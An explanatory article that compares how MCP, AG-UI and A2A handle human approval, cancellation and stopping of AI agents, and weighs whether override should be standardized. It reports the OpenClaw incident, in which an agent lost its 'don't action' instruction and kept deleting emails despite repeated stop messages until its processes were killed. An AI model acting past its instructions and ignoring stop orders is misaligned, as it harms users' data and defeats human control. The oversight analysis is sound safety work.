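# Should human override of AI agents be a standardized open protocol?

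## What overriding an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, with tools that let it take actions such as sending a message, buying something, deleting a file or handing a task to another agent. Overriding an agent means making a person's decision prevail over the agent's. A person can do this by setting limits in advance, by refusing a particular action, or by stopping the agent while it works. Vendors mostly build these controls in their own way, each with its own prompts, settings and stop buttons. Whether they should follow a common open standard instead became a practical question once people began running agents from several vendors side by side, and a more pressing one once those vendors had settled on a common way for agents to call tools.

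### The agent loop

A model without tools can only produce text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes such a model listing steps for the user to carry out, such as opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. With tools, the model can carry out these steps itself. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

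One turn of the loop begins when the client, the application through which a person uses or supervises the agent, sends the model the person's goal and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a proposed tool call, which contains a tool's name and its input values, such as a payee, an amount and an account number for a payment tool. Ordinary software, not the model, executes the call. The result goes back to the model as new text, and the model proposes another call or ends the task.

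Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with travel expenses. A user asks the agent to submit receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each receipt photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim. The employer's system then flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not have the cap amount, so it may pause to ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the shared drive before trying again.

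The model never touches the expense system itself. It only produces a request, which other software can hold, show to someone, or discard before it is executed, and this gives people a chance to override the model. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment it runs in, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. An instruction to the model works only as long as the model follows it, whereas a check in the harness or in the tool can block a call whatever the model writes.

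### An invoice and two agents

Suppose a firm uses a purchasing agent from vendor A. The agent has matched an invoice for €4,800 to an order and proposes to pay it. It has no access to the firm's bank account, so it delegates the transfer to a payments agent from vendor B. One employee supervises both agents, each in its own client.

Nothing about this is exotic. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the splitting of a task among specialised agents as a common pattern, and one that increasingly crosses the boundaries between organisations. (The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. A draft has no official standing.)

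The employee, or the firm on the employee's behalf, can step in at different moments. Before the run, the firm can give *consent*, which is standing permission for certain actions over a set period, such as paying known suppliers up to €1,000 each until the end of the quarter. The €4,800 invoice exceeds that limit, so the transfer needs *approval*, a yes or no to one specific action before it happens. The employee can also order an *interruption*, a pause or stop from outside, at any moment, even if neither agent has asked for anything.

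Existing products mix the three. In Anthropic's applications, a user can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so that the agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. For longer jobs, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has a Plan Mode, in which the user reviews, edits and approves a whole plan before work starts. Anthropic added it because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval. Plan Mode is closer to a narrow form of consent than to approval, because a single yes covers dozens of actions that the user has seen only in outline.

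People also rely less on manual approval and more on interruption as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work from the agent's start to its next stop. Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong.

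That reading is plausible for programmers, who can usually undo a bad edit. It applies poorly to the invoice, because interrupting the agent after the money has left achieves little. Such cases are rare in the traffic Anthropic examined. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, though nearly half of that traffic was software engineering. Interruption is also hard to time. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, hardly enough for a supervisor to notice a mistake. Turns at the 99.9th percentile had grown to more than 45 minutes by January 2026, by which time the supervisor may well be doing something else.

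### Asking to pause and being made to stop

An agent that stops to ask a question may look the same on screen as one that a person has stopped, but an agent stops to ask only if it recognises that it should. A human override should work even if the agent has recognised no reason to stop, and even if its model is pursuing the wrong goal with complete confidence.

Agents stop to consult the user fairly often. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of the stops it initiated, 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to seek approval before an action. Users interrupted for different reasons, 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or a correction and 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these were problems that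 the agent had not raised. Anthropic's researchers add that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

An incident in February 2026 showed what happens when only the first kind of halt is available. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that it triggered compaction, a step in which agent software condenses a long history to fit the amount of text the model can take in, and the instruction was lost. Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's account and described a screenshot in which Yue typed four increasingly urgent messages between 6:00 and 6:03 in the evening, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands to delete mail. Yue could not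 stop it from a phone and ran to the computer it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* printed a message to the agent saying that it halted only when Yue killed every process on the machine. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

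Two controls failed here for much the same reason: both were only written instructions to the model. The requirement for approval was in the model's working text and disappeared when that text was condensed. The stop messages reached the conversation but did not stop the software that executed the commands. Killing the processes worked because it did not require the model's cooperation.

A rule in the surrounding software can also halt an agent. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an Internet-Draft, proposes a controller outside the agent that freezes a session whenever a policy calls for human judgement. The session stays frozen until a person decides or a time limit expires, and the agent cannot opt out. The draft's five built-in triggers are conditions such as a policy match, a crossed threshold or the agent's own declared uncertainty. They do not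 include a person simply wanting the agent to stop, so Sato goes too far in presenting the frozen state as an implementation of a "stop" button. A rule written in advance catches only what its author foresaw, and nobody had foreseen Yue's problem.

### Message, screen, conduct and duty

People who argue about "standardising the stop button" often mean different things by it. A protocol is a set of agreed messages, with rules for sending and answering them, that lets separately built software work together. An interface is what the person sees and presses. Required behaviour is what the agent's software must do when a message arrives. A legal duty binds a company or a person, whatever messages their software exchanges.

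| Layer | What it settles | If the employee wants to stop the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | The form of messages between programs | How vendor A's software tells vendor B's software to stop |
| Interface | What the person sees and can do | Where the stop button is, and whether the screen shows payee and amount |
| Required behaviour | What must follow a message | Whether B's agent drops the transfer at once or finishes those already in its queue |
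| Legal duty | Who must provide the control and who answers for its failure | Whether the firm, vendor A or vendor B is liable if the money goes out anyway |

An override can work at one layer and fail at the next. Vendor B's software may receive a correctly formatted stop message and keep running. Or it may stop whenever it receives one, but the employee may have to search three menus to find the button that sends it.

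The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common standard for tool calling. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, leaves the choice of interface to whoever builds the application and says there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a call. In standards documents, a "MUST" is a condition of compliance, while a "SHOULD" is a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. An earlier version, Model Context Protocol (2025), explains the weaker wording by saying that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". An ordinary payment request looks the same to the program receiving it whether or not a person reviewed it.

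Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, in Sato's paraphrase, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure. A legislature can require this ability without specifying the messages used to carry out the interruption. A purchasing agent may or may not count as high-risk under the Act.

### How tool calling became common

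Before late 2024, a developer who wanted a model to read from a company's file store or ticket system generally wrote a custom connector for that pairing. On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), created by its engineers David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, to replace these connectors with a single protocol (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). The owner of a service puts an MCP server in front of it, and the developer of an AI application includes an MCP client. The client requests a list of tools from the server, the model picks one, the client sends the call, and the server returns the result.

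Anthropic's rivals adopted MCP quickly. In late March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced support across the company's products, which Dubach, in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, took as a sign that the contest over standards was nearly over. Google followed in April. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic handed MCP to a new body under the Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported more than 10,000 published servers and named ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the adopters. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. Downloads include automated rebuilds and so overstate the number of users, but MCP is still the common standard.

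Anthropic says it chose an open standard partly because developers can build security into shared infrastructure once instead of patching it together for each deployment, and partly because competition then depends on the quality of the agent rather than on control of the integrations. Both arguments seem to apply just as well to override. In *counter-sign*, another Internet-Draft, H. Kumaresan (2026) writes that existing protocols standardise how agents reach tools and one another, but not how a human authorises a specific action in a way that others can verify afterwards. According to Kumaresan, approval is often a button in a chat tool or a flag inside one vendor's platform, and in many designs the service that asked for the approval could also have fabricated it. Kumaresan works for a firm called Countersign Labs and is proposing the remedy, so these claims should be read with some caution.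 In July 2026, MCP gained a better way for a tool to pause for a person's answer.

The comparison is weak, though, because a vendor gains much less from adopting a shared stop message than from adopting a shared format for tool calls, which gives it access to thousands of services at once. A fault in the stop message may also stay hidden until someone needs to stop an agent, whereas a fault in the tool-call format becomes apparent the first time a call fails.

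### The possible answers

Leaving override to vendors gives the employee with the €4,800 invoice two sets of controls, however good the two products are. Pressing stop in A's client ends A's loop but may not affect the transfer that B's agent has already accepted. Vendors do know their products, though, and a coding agent and a payments agent need different screens. The design is also far from settled, and Anthropic is still exploring how a user should steer several of its own agents working in parallel.

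Vendors could instead share only the messages, so that A's software can pass on an approval or a stop in a form that B's software understands. *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposed such a protocol for confirmations, in which people approve an agent's proposed actions before they are carried out. The draft expired in April 2026. Shared messages would spare the employee from repeating a decision in every client, but vendor B could still ignore them.

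A standard could also specify what an agent does when told to stop. B's agent, for example, would start no new transfers and report which ones had already been sent. This is what the employee needs, but it is harder to agree on because the right response differs between a half-finished payment and a half-written document. Someone also has to test whether products comply.

The remaining option is to mandate override by law, which would bind vendors that decline to join a voluntary scheme. The US government has so far leaned toward industry-led standards instead. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* (February 2026), a statement from NIST, the federal standards agency, backs such standards and warns of a fragmented ecosystem. Any legislature that writes technical detail into a statute would have difficulty keeping it current. MCP's maintainers,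 for example, announced in Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) that they will revise the specification every six months. The approaches can also be combined. A law could require that a payments agent have a working stop, a standard could define the stop message and the response to it, and each vendor could still design its own button.

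## What existing agent protocols already cover

Any new standard for override would have to work alongside protocols that developers already use, three of which include some form of approval or stop. MCP connects an agent to its tools. AG-UI, the Agent User Interaction Protocol, connects an agent to the application where a person follows its work. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent hand a task to another. Paying the €4,800 invoice could involve all three. Vendor A's client displays the purchasing agent's work through AG-UI, the purchasing agent delegates the transfer to vendor B's agent through A2A, and B's agent calls the bank's payment tool through MCP.

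Each protocol gives software a workable way to pause and request input, but offers much less to a person who wants to stop the software.

### Questions from an MCP server

The June 2025 version of MCP introduced elicitation, which lets a server ask the user a question through the client. In form mode, the original kind of elicitation, the server sends a message such as "Pay €4,800 to this supplier?" with a schema, a machine-readable description of the expected answer. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* limits forms to text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list to keep them simple for clients and users.

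The client replies with one of three actions. "Accept" means the user submitted the form, "decline" means the user refused, and "cancel" means the user closed the dialog or pressed Escape without choosing. The bank's server can therefore drop a payment that the employee declined and ask again later about one that the employee dismissed without choosing.

A client that supports elicitation MUST show which server sent the request, MUST offer clear ways to decline and cancel, and MUST let the user review and change a form before sending it. But clients don't have to support elicitation. A client indicates in each request whether it does, and a server MUST NOT send elicitation requests to a client that doesn't. If B's client can't collect a confirmation the bank wants, the bank's server has to refuse the payment, find another channel or go ahead without asking. A form can also steer the answer,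 because servers may preset any field and clients that support presets SHOULD fill them in. An approval box could therefore reach the employee already ticked.

URL mode, added in November 2025, handles answers that should not pass through the client. A server MUST NOT use a form to ask for passwords, access keys or payment credentials. It sends a web address instead, and the client opens the page only after the user has seen the full address and agreed. The client must open the page in a way that prevents both itself and the model from reading what the user types there. The server MUST verify that the person on the page is the one who started the request. Otherwise an attacker could start a request, trick someone else into opening the link, and attach that person's account to the attacker's session.

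URL mode can provide the strongest approval for a large payment in any of the three protocols, because the employee answers the bank directly and not through B's software. However, the employee has to deal with one more vendor's screen. An "accept" in URL mode means only that the user agreed to open the page. The client finds out whether the user finished there by retrying the tool call.

### How a tool call waits for the answer

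Until July 2026, a server asked its question by sending the client a separate request during the tool call, which meant holding a connection open. This worked poorly for large services, which spread requests across many identical copies of a server, because the unfinished exchange was tied to one copy. Requests are now self-contained, so any copy can handle any request. *The 2026-07-28 Specification* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) describes this as one of the changes developers had asked for most.

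With the new method, which Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out, the bank's confirmation works like this:

1. B's client sends the payment call, with the payee, the account number and the amount.
2. The bank's server returns a result of type `input_required`. It contains the question and, usually, a field called `requestState`, which holds text that only the server can interpret. The original request is now over.
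3. The client puts the question to the employee.
4. The client sends the same call again under a new request number, and includes the answer and an unchanged copy of `requestState`.
5. The server uses that copy to work out where it had got to, and then makes the payment or asks for whatever is still missing.

Nothing needs to run on the server while the employee thinks. Servers MUST NOT assume that a client will answer or retry. If no answer comes, the client does not repeat the call, so the server has nothing to execute and the payment does not go through. This follows from the design of the exchange, since no rule explicitly requires it.

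The repeated call is the weak point. `requestState` passes through the client, so the server MUST treat it as possibly altered by an attacker. If `requestState` affects authorisation, the server MUST protect it against tampering and reject any copy that fails the check. MCP recommends but does not require three further checks: that the same user is presenting it, that a short time limit has not expired, and that the repeated call matches the original. To check the match, the server can store a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the call's main inputs.

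That last check ties an approval to a particular payment. Without it, a faulty or malicious client could get approval for a €48 payment and attach it to a call for €4,800. The server also decides which inputs count as the main ones, and if the digest covered the amount but not the account number, a client could send the approved amount to a different account. The three checks alone don't prevent the same approval from being used twice.

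Approvals also became harder for outsiders to trace. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July version removed the identifier that URL-mode questions had carried since November. A server that needs an identifier now puts its own inside `requestState`, where no other party can read it. An auditor following one approval from the bank's server to the employee's screen would need the server operator's cooperation.

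### What MCP leaves to the client

The server initiates elicitation. A client can also prompt the user itself before it sends a call, as Claude's applications do for actions set to "needs approval". This prompt produces no MCP message.

In Model Context Protocol, user consent to tool calls is recommended but not required, so a client that sends every call without asking anyone still complies. The overview on the protocol's official site includes the sentence "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", where a host is the application the person uses. However, under the overview's own rules, words such as "must" are binding only when they appear in capitals, and this one does not. The more detailed rules for tool calls are also recommendations: clients SHOULD ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, SHOULD show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, and SHOULD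 keep a log.

A client also cannot safely let the server decide which operations are sensitive. A server may attach annotations that describe how a tool behaves, but clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server. Each vendor must therefore decide for itself which calls are sensitive. The employee may get a prompt for the bank payment in B's client but not in another vendor's.

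### Cancelling a call or a task in MCP

A person's stop command has to go from the client to the server. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets a client cancel an earlier request that still appears to be in progress. When the server is a program on the same machine, the client sends a notice with the request's number and, optionally, a reason. Over the web, the client closes the connection it was using to receive the response, and the server MUST treat that as a cancellation.

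The rules for handling the notice are weaker. The server SHOULD stop processing, but MAY ignore the notice if it has already finished or if the request "cannot be cancelled". It SHOULD NOT send a response, and the client SHOULD ignore one that arrives late. Both rules make sense for a search query that nobody needs any more, but they cause a problem for a bank transfer. The money may have left just before the notice arrived, and the client should ignore the only message that would have told the employee so. B's developers would have to add a separate call to check the payment's status.

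Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an optional extension for longer jobs. The server replies to a tool call with a task number, and the client periodically checks the task's status. If the server needs an answer from the user, the status changes to `input_required`. Each question has a key that the server may not reuse within the same task, so a late answer cannot be matched to a newer question.

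The client can request cancellation here as well, and the server must acknowledge the request, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may remain "working" after the acknowledgement, and the task may still complete. A stop button that turned grey on acknowledgement would mislead the person who pressed it into thinking the work had stopped.

The July revision also removed the request that let clients list a server's tasks. Someone who wants to halt everything an agent has started on a server now depends on the client having kept every task ID.

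### One interrupt in AG-UI

In AG-UI, an "interrupt" is a pause that the agent starts to get an answer. It is usually a request for approval rather than an interruption in the sense used so far.

If A's purchasing agent needs the employee's approval before delegating the €4,800 transfer, AG-UI's *Interrupts* specifies that the agent first sends a snapshot of its messages and any state it will need later. The agent then ends its run (its current stretch of work) with the outcome "interrupt" and a list of open questions.

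Every question has an `id` and a `reason`, such as `tool_call` for a decision on a proposed tool call or `confirmation` for a yes or no about something else. A question about a tool call must also include that call's number. The agent can add a readable `message`, a `responseSchema` that describes the expected answer, and an `expiresAt` time.

A's client displays the question. When the employee decides, the client starts a new run in the same thread and passes it the question's `id`, a status and the answer. The status is "resolved" if the employee responded and "cancelled" if the employee abandoned the question without a meaningful answer. A refusal also counts as "resolved", with `approved: false` in the answer, so software that checked only the status could not distinguish approval from refusal. If the employee approves, the agent carries out the call and reports the result under the number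 of the original proposal. The proposal, decision and outcome form a record that someone can check later.

The answer must cover every open question from the run at once. If the agent asks about three emails, the employee can approve two and cancel the third, but cannot approve two and leave the third for later. Until the answers arrive, the agent must reject any new input on the thread that does not include them. This prevents an agent from carrying on with a half-approved plan. It also prevents the employee from sending a message that only asks which order the invoice belongs to before deciding whether to pay it. MCP's Tasks extension is more flexible because a server may accept some of the answers and wait for the rest.

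If the agent sets an expiry time, a client must not send an answer after that time, and a late answer produces an error. Without an expiry time, the employee could approve the transfer a week later, after a colleague had paid the invoice by hand. AG-UI also requires that a client can safely send the same answer twice, so a client that loses its connection and tries again should not cause a second payment.

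Approval with edits is the most useful part of the design. If the supplier has issued a credit note for €500, the employee can correct the amount to €4,300 and approve in one step. The corrected inputs replace the agent's proposal completely, so the client must resend the payee and account number with the new amount. If the client sent only the correction, the agent would have to merge two versions and might make a payment nobody had looked at. An agent signals that it accepts edits by including a field for them in the `responseSchema`.

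An earlier draft of these rules, AG-UI's *Interrupt-Aware Run Lifecycle Proposal*, allowed only one question per run, made the question's `id` optional and had no rules on expiry or repeated answers. Even a seemingly simple yes-or-no exchange needed several additions. The current rules do not ensure that the employee sees the real payment. The `message` is free text from the agent's side, so if a client displays only the message, the employee has to trust that it matches the inputs of the proposed call.

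### How LangGraph and Strands connect

Developers seldom write their own code for pausing an agent. They build on a framework, a library that supplies the agent's loop and usually its own way of suspending it. An adapter then translates between the framework and AG-UI.

The adapter for Strands, Amazon Web Services' agent framework, reports Strands' own interrupts as the structured outcome described above. The adapter for LangGraph, another common framework, can do the same, but the developer has to switch this on. By default it sends an older custom event called `on_interrupt`, because some existing clients resume LangGraph agents with an older command and stop resuming them once they receive the structured outcome.

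AG-UI treats a run that ends without an explicit outcome as a normal completion. If a client written only for the new format connects to a LangGraph agent with default settings, it could well show the employee a finished job while a request for approval sits unread in a custom event. No money would be sent without approval, but the supplier would not get paid and nobody would know why.

This illustrates a general difficulty with shared override signals. Both frameworks support AG-UI, so a buyer comparing their feature lists would see no difference. But whether a client can read an agent's request depends on a setting, so the buyer would learn more from testing the two products together than from the lists.

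### Waiting and cancelling in A2A

A2A covers the step from A's agent to B's. Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), counts more than 150 supporting organisations.

The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. A's agent sees a public description of B's agent, a task number and the states the task passes through, but not B's model, tools, memory or plan. A's side can therefore learn about the need for a human decision only through these states.

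In version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, a task has one of nine states. It can be submitted or working, and it can end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. A placeholder state applies when no value is set. In the other two states, the task waits for something from outside. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines `INPUT_REQUIRED` as meaning that the agent needs more input from the user, and `AUTH_REQUIRED` as meaning that it needs authentication to continue.

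An early A2A specification, from May 2025, describes the purpose of `AUTH_REQUIRED` as obtaining further credentials, such as a login for a tool that the agent would use on the user's behalf. If the employee logs in to the bank, B's agent gains access to the account, but the employee has not agreed to this particular transfer. To get that agreement, B's agent would have to ask for it using `INPUT_REQUIRED`.

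A's agent answers such a question by sending a message that quotes the task number. The message can contain text or structured data, but it has no standard field for a yes or a no, so the two vendors must agree separately on what counts as approval. The protocol also doesn't guarantee that a person was involved. In Ghumare's sample code, the program that delegates the work gives its own message the role "user". If A's model answered B's question without consulting anybody, B's agent could not distinguish that reply from the employee's decision.

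A's agent sends a cancel request to stop a task. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* says that, "if supported", the caller should then expect no more updates on the task. If the task has already ended, the request returns an error, which is more helpful than MCP's lack of a response because A's side learns that the stop came too late.

One default setting makes cancelling a task harder. Unless the caller asks for an immediate reply, the request that starts a task does not return until the task has ended or is waiting for input. Until then, A's agent may not have the ID it needs to cancel the task. The agent can avoid this by asking for an immediate reply or by streaming the task's updates, but a developer who had not thought about cancellation might not set up either.

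### Where the gaps are

The table sets the protocols side by side. MCP has two columns because an ordinary tool call and a task behave differently.

| | MCP tool call | MCP task (extension) | AG-UI interrupt | A2A task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start the pause | The server | The server | The agent | The remote agent |
| What ties the answer to the action | `requestState`, with a match to the original call only recommended | A key that is unique within the task | The question's `id`, plus the call number for tool calls | The task number |
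| What happens on silence | The client does not repeat the call, so the server has nothing to execute | The task waits, and the server may fail it once any time limit has passed | The thread stays blocked, and a late answer is an error if the agent set an expiry time | The task waits, and the waiting state has no deadline of its own |
| Can a person stop the agent unasked | Only one request at a time, and the server SHOULD stop | Only one task at a time, and the server need only acknowledge | The interrupt rules include no message for this | Only one task at a time, if the remote agent supports cancelling |
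| Does a stop reach delegated agents | The cancellation rules do not require it | The cancellation rules do not require it | The interrupt rules do not cover it | The caller cannot see what happens beyond the remote agent |

The row on silence is the least worrying, because none of these protocols treats a missing answer as approval. But they have no common time limit on approvals. An approval should lapse when the facts behind it may have changed, and at present this depends on whether each developer set an expiry.

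In every column of the row on pauses, the software that is about to act decides whether to stop and ask. An employee who wants time to check the order has no message for telling the software to wait. The employee can cancel, but a cancelled A2A task cannot be resumed, and sending it another message produces an error. People whose only option is to cancel the task may hesitate to intervene, especially when they only suspect a problem.

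Another limit is that an MCP cancellation ends one tool call but leaves the loop that produced it running. Unless B's client also halts the loop, the model may propose the payment again. Agent Client Protocol (2026), which links code editors to coding agents, comes closer to a proper stop because it has a separate message for cancelling at the session level. It also lets either side ask to cancel a single request, though support for this is optional, as in MCP.

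The problem grows when the employee's stop has to cross from one protocol into another. When the employee presses stop in A's client, A's software would have to cancel the A2A task, and B's software would then have to send an MCP cancellation to the bank. A cannot check through A2A whether B's software did so. The bank's server may also ignore a cancellation that arrives too late, without notifying anyone. The money could therefore still go out even if every program followed its own protocol correctly.

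Approvals also lose information along the same route, in the opposite direction. The bank's server may have tied its question to the exact payee and amount. If B's agent passes that question to A's agent as an A2A message, the answer is tied only to a task number. A's client may then display the question as an AG-UI interrupt with another identifier. The employee's approval goes back through the same translations, and when it reaches the bank, nothing common to all three protocols shows what the employee saw.

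Some of this needs no new protocol. MCP's maintainers could require, rather than recommend, that an approval match its original call, and AG-UI's maintainers could make expiry times compulsory for payments and deletions. Both changes would use existing fields. Protocols would need new rules, and probably new messages, to let a person start a pause, to pass a stop from agent to agent, and to report what had already happened by then. Proposals such as CHEQ and HEM address parts of the approval process.

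MCP's lead maintainers have acknowledged some of the missing pieces. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) describe "a clear need to steer work mid-flight". They also note that MCP's way of granting access assumes a person at a browser, while more and more callers are agents that act for an absent user or pass narrower permissions to other agents. They list both as future work. The next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027, and any proposal that is not ready will move to a later release rather than delay that date.

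## Deciding which parts of override should be common

A standard that fills the gaps in MCP, AG-UI and A2A could specify a little or a lot. The narrowest version would define only the message format, and a broader one would add the required behaviour. A standard could also set thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval, such as any payment above €1,000, and even prescribe the design of the approval screen.

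### What the main proposals ask for

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes in some detail what override should achieve. A companion report on the risks of agents, published with it in July, defines interruptibility as human operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, using mechanisms the agent cannot tamper with. Where agents work across organisations, the report makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that distributes work among the agents, responsible for keeping oversight coherent. For the €4,800 invoice, that operator would probably be the firm or vendor A, and neither can see inside B's agent.

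The main report notes that oversight tools are still mostly built into individual systems. It calls the standardisation of agent protocols an "area of mutual interest", because such protocols work only if the whole industry adopts them. This supports common protocols in general but doesn't settle how much of a pause or an approval they should cover.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in October 2026 that someone with the right authority must be able to suspend a model or switch it off at any time, even partway through a job. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports his advice that companies treat models like powerful insiders, who can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. In his essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026), he says the industry needs to "standardize on"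 containment technology, while each organisation should decide for itself what a model may access and do. This division is sensible, though Microsoft has an interest in it because it sells approval features in Copilot Studio, which customers have more reason to buy if they keep controls separate from models.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published a month earlier, is a 37-page document meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It covers the company's in-house AI (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*) and requires models to accept shutdown (THE Journal, September 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). But a model that accepts shutdown still needs a channel to receive the order, and a code for one company's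 models cannot provide that channel between vendors.

The US government's programme is more about interoperability than override. NIST organised it around industry-led standards, community-led open-source protocols, and research into agent security and identity. Industry leadership brings a risk of capture. The programme's web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promises voluntary guidelines and an effort to reduce barriers to interoperable protocols, but does not mention approvals or stops. The identity research still matters for approvals and stops, because B's agent should obey a stop only from someone entitled to send one.

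### Message format: six consoles and twenty agents

Some controls don't become more useful when other companies adopt them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "oversight layer" for a system that detects when someone should intervene in an agent's work and provides an interface for doing so. The paper points out that an oversight layer helps even if few firms have one, whereas a communication protocol helps only if both parties use it.

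This weakens the case for a broad standard. The stop button in A's client doesn't work any better if another vendor has the same button. But once A's agent has handed the transfer to B's agent, the two companies' products have to communicate to stop it, and a shared stop message is then as useful as a shared way to delegate.

A common format saves engineering work. Suppose a large company has 20 agents from various vendors and 6 supervision consoles, the screens from which its departments watch and control agents. If every console must work with every agent and each product has its own format, the company needs 6 × 20 = 120 adaptors. With a common format, each product needs only one, so the total is 6 + 20 = 26. Adding another agent then requires one new adaptor instead of six.

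| Consoles | Agents | Adaptors without a standard | Adaptors with a standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 7 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 26 |

A small firm with one console gains nothing. The large company gains less than the last row shows if it doesn't need every pairing. Its finance department, for example, has no reason to supervise the coding agents. If the company needs only 40 of the 120 pairings, the saving falls from 94 adaptors to 14.

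The calculation also assumes that the common format has no incompatible variants. LangGraph's default setting, which hides approval requests from some AG-UI clients, shows how an option can break compatibility. If a standard allowed two incompatible ways of reporting a pause, half the agents used each, and every console understood only one, then 60 of the 120 pairings would fail. Requiring every console to support both would fix this but take six more adaptors. Options are therefore acceptable if one side has to support all of them.

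A shared stop message saves even more work when agents delegate. If any two of the 20 agents can hand work to each other, 190 pairs need an agreed way to pass on a stop command, whereas a shared message needs only 20 implementations. Vendors that already use A2A could add the message to it, which would be much less work than adopting a new protocol.

Vendors would give up little at this layer because their designs are already similar. Bengio and colleagues found that LangChain's framework lets a person approve, edit or reject each tool call, and that Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers either a plain confirmation or a return of control, in which the person can change the inputs first. AG-UI similarly offers approval with edits. A common format for approvals would mostly codify what developers have already built. A vendor that invents a new kind of intervention would be at a disadvantage if the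 format had no field for it, so the format would need room for extensions.

### Required behaviour: chains and records

If only the message format were common, the employee could send one stop message to 20 agents and get 20 different responses. A poor response anywhere in the chain from A's agent to B's agent to the bank could make the stop fail. A shared rule that each agent passes the stop to any agent it has delegated to would help the employee more than any refinement of the message.

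Common behaviour also makes records comparable. Chan and colleagues suggest that oversight layers could show which agents most often propose actions that people reject, and that insurers could use the figures. If an agent makes 1,000 requests for approval, and people refuse 40 and close another 60 without answering, a vendor that counts only refusals reports a rejection rate of 4%. A vendor that also counts closed dialogs as refusals reports 10%, so a buyer comparing the two figures would see a difference caused only by the counting method.

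Work on the record format has begun. OpenTelemetry, an open software-monitoring project cited by Bengio and colleagues, is defining vendor-neutral terms for agent actions. Nadella wants every meaningful action to leave "tamper-proof human readable evidence", and wants nobody to rely on a model's own account of what it did. Shared terms would not stop a vendor from falsifying its log, but they would let an auditor compare A's log of a delegated payment with B's.

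The main loss from standardizing override is flexibility. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework with a "containment ladder", which starts by slowing an agent's tool calls, then cuts off sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch that allows no recovery. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, distinguishes between stopping, escalating to a person and retrying with a revised plan. Both approaches are reasonable and neither has displaced the other, so a standard that prescribed one would needlessly exclude the other. A standard could instead require that no new payment starts after a stop and let each vendor choose how to ensure it.

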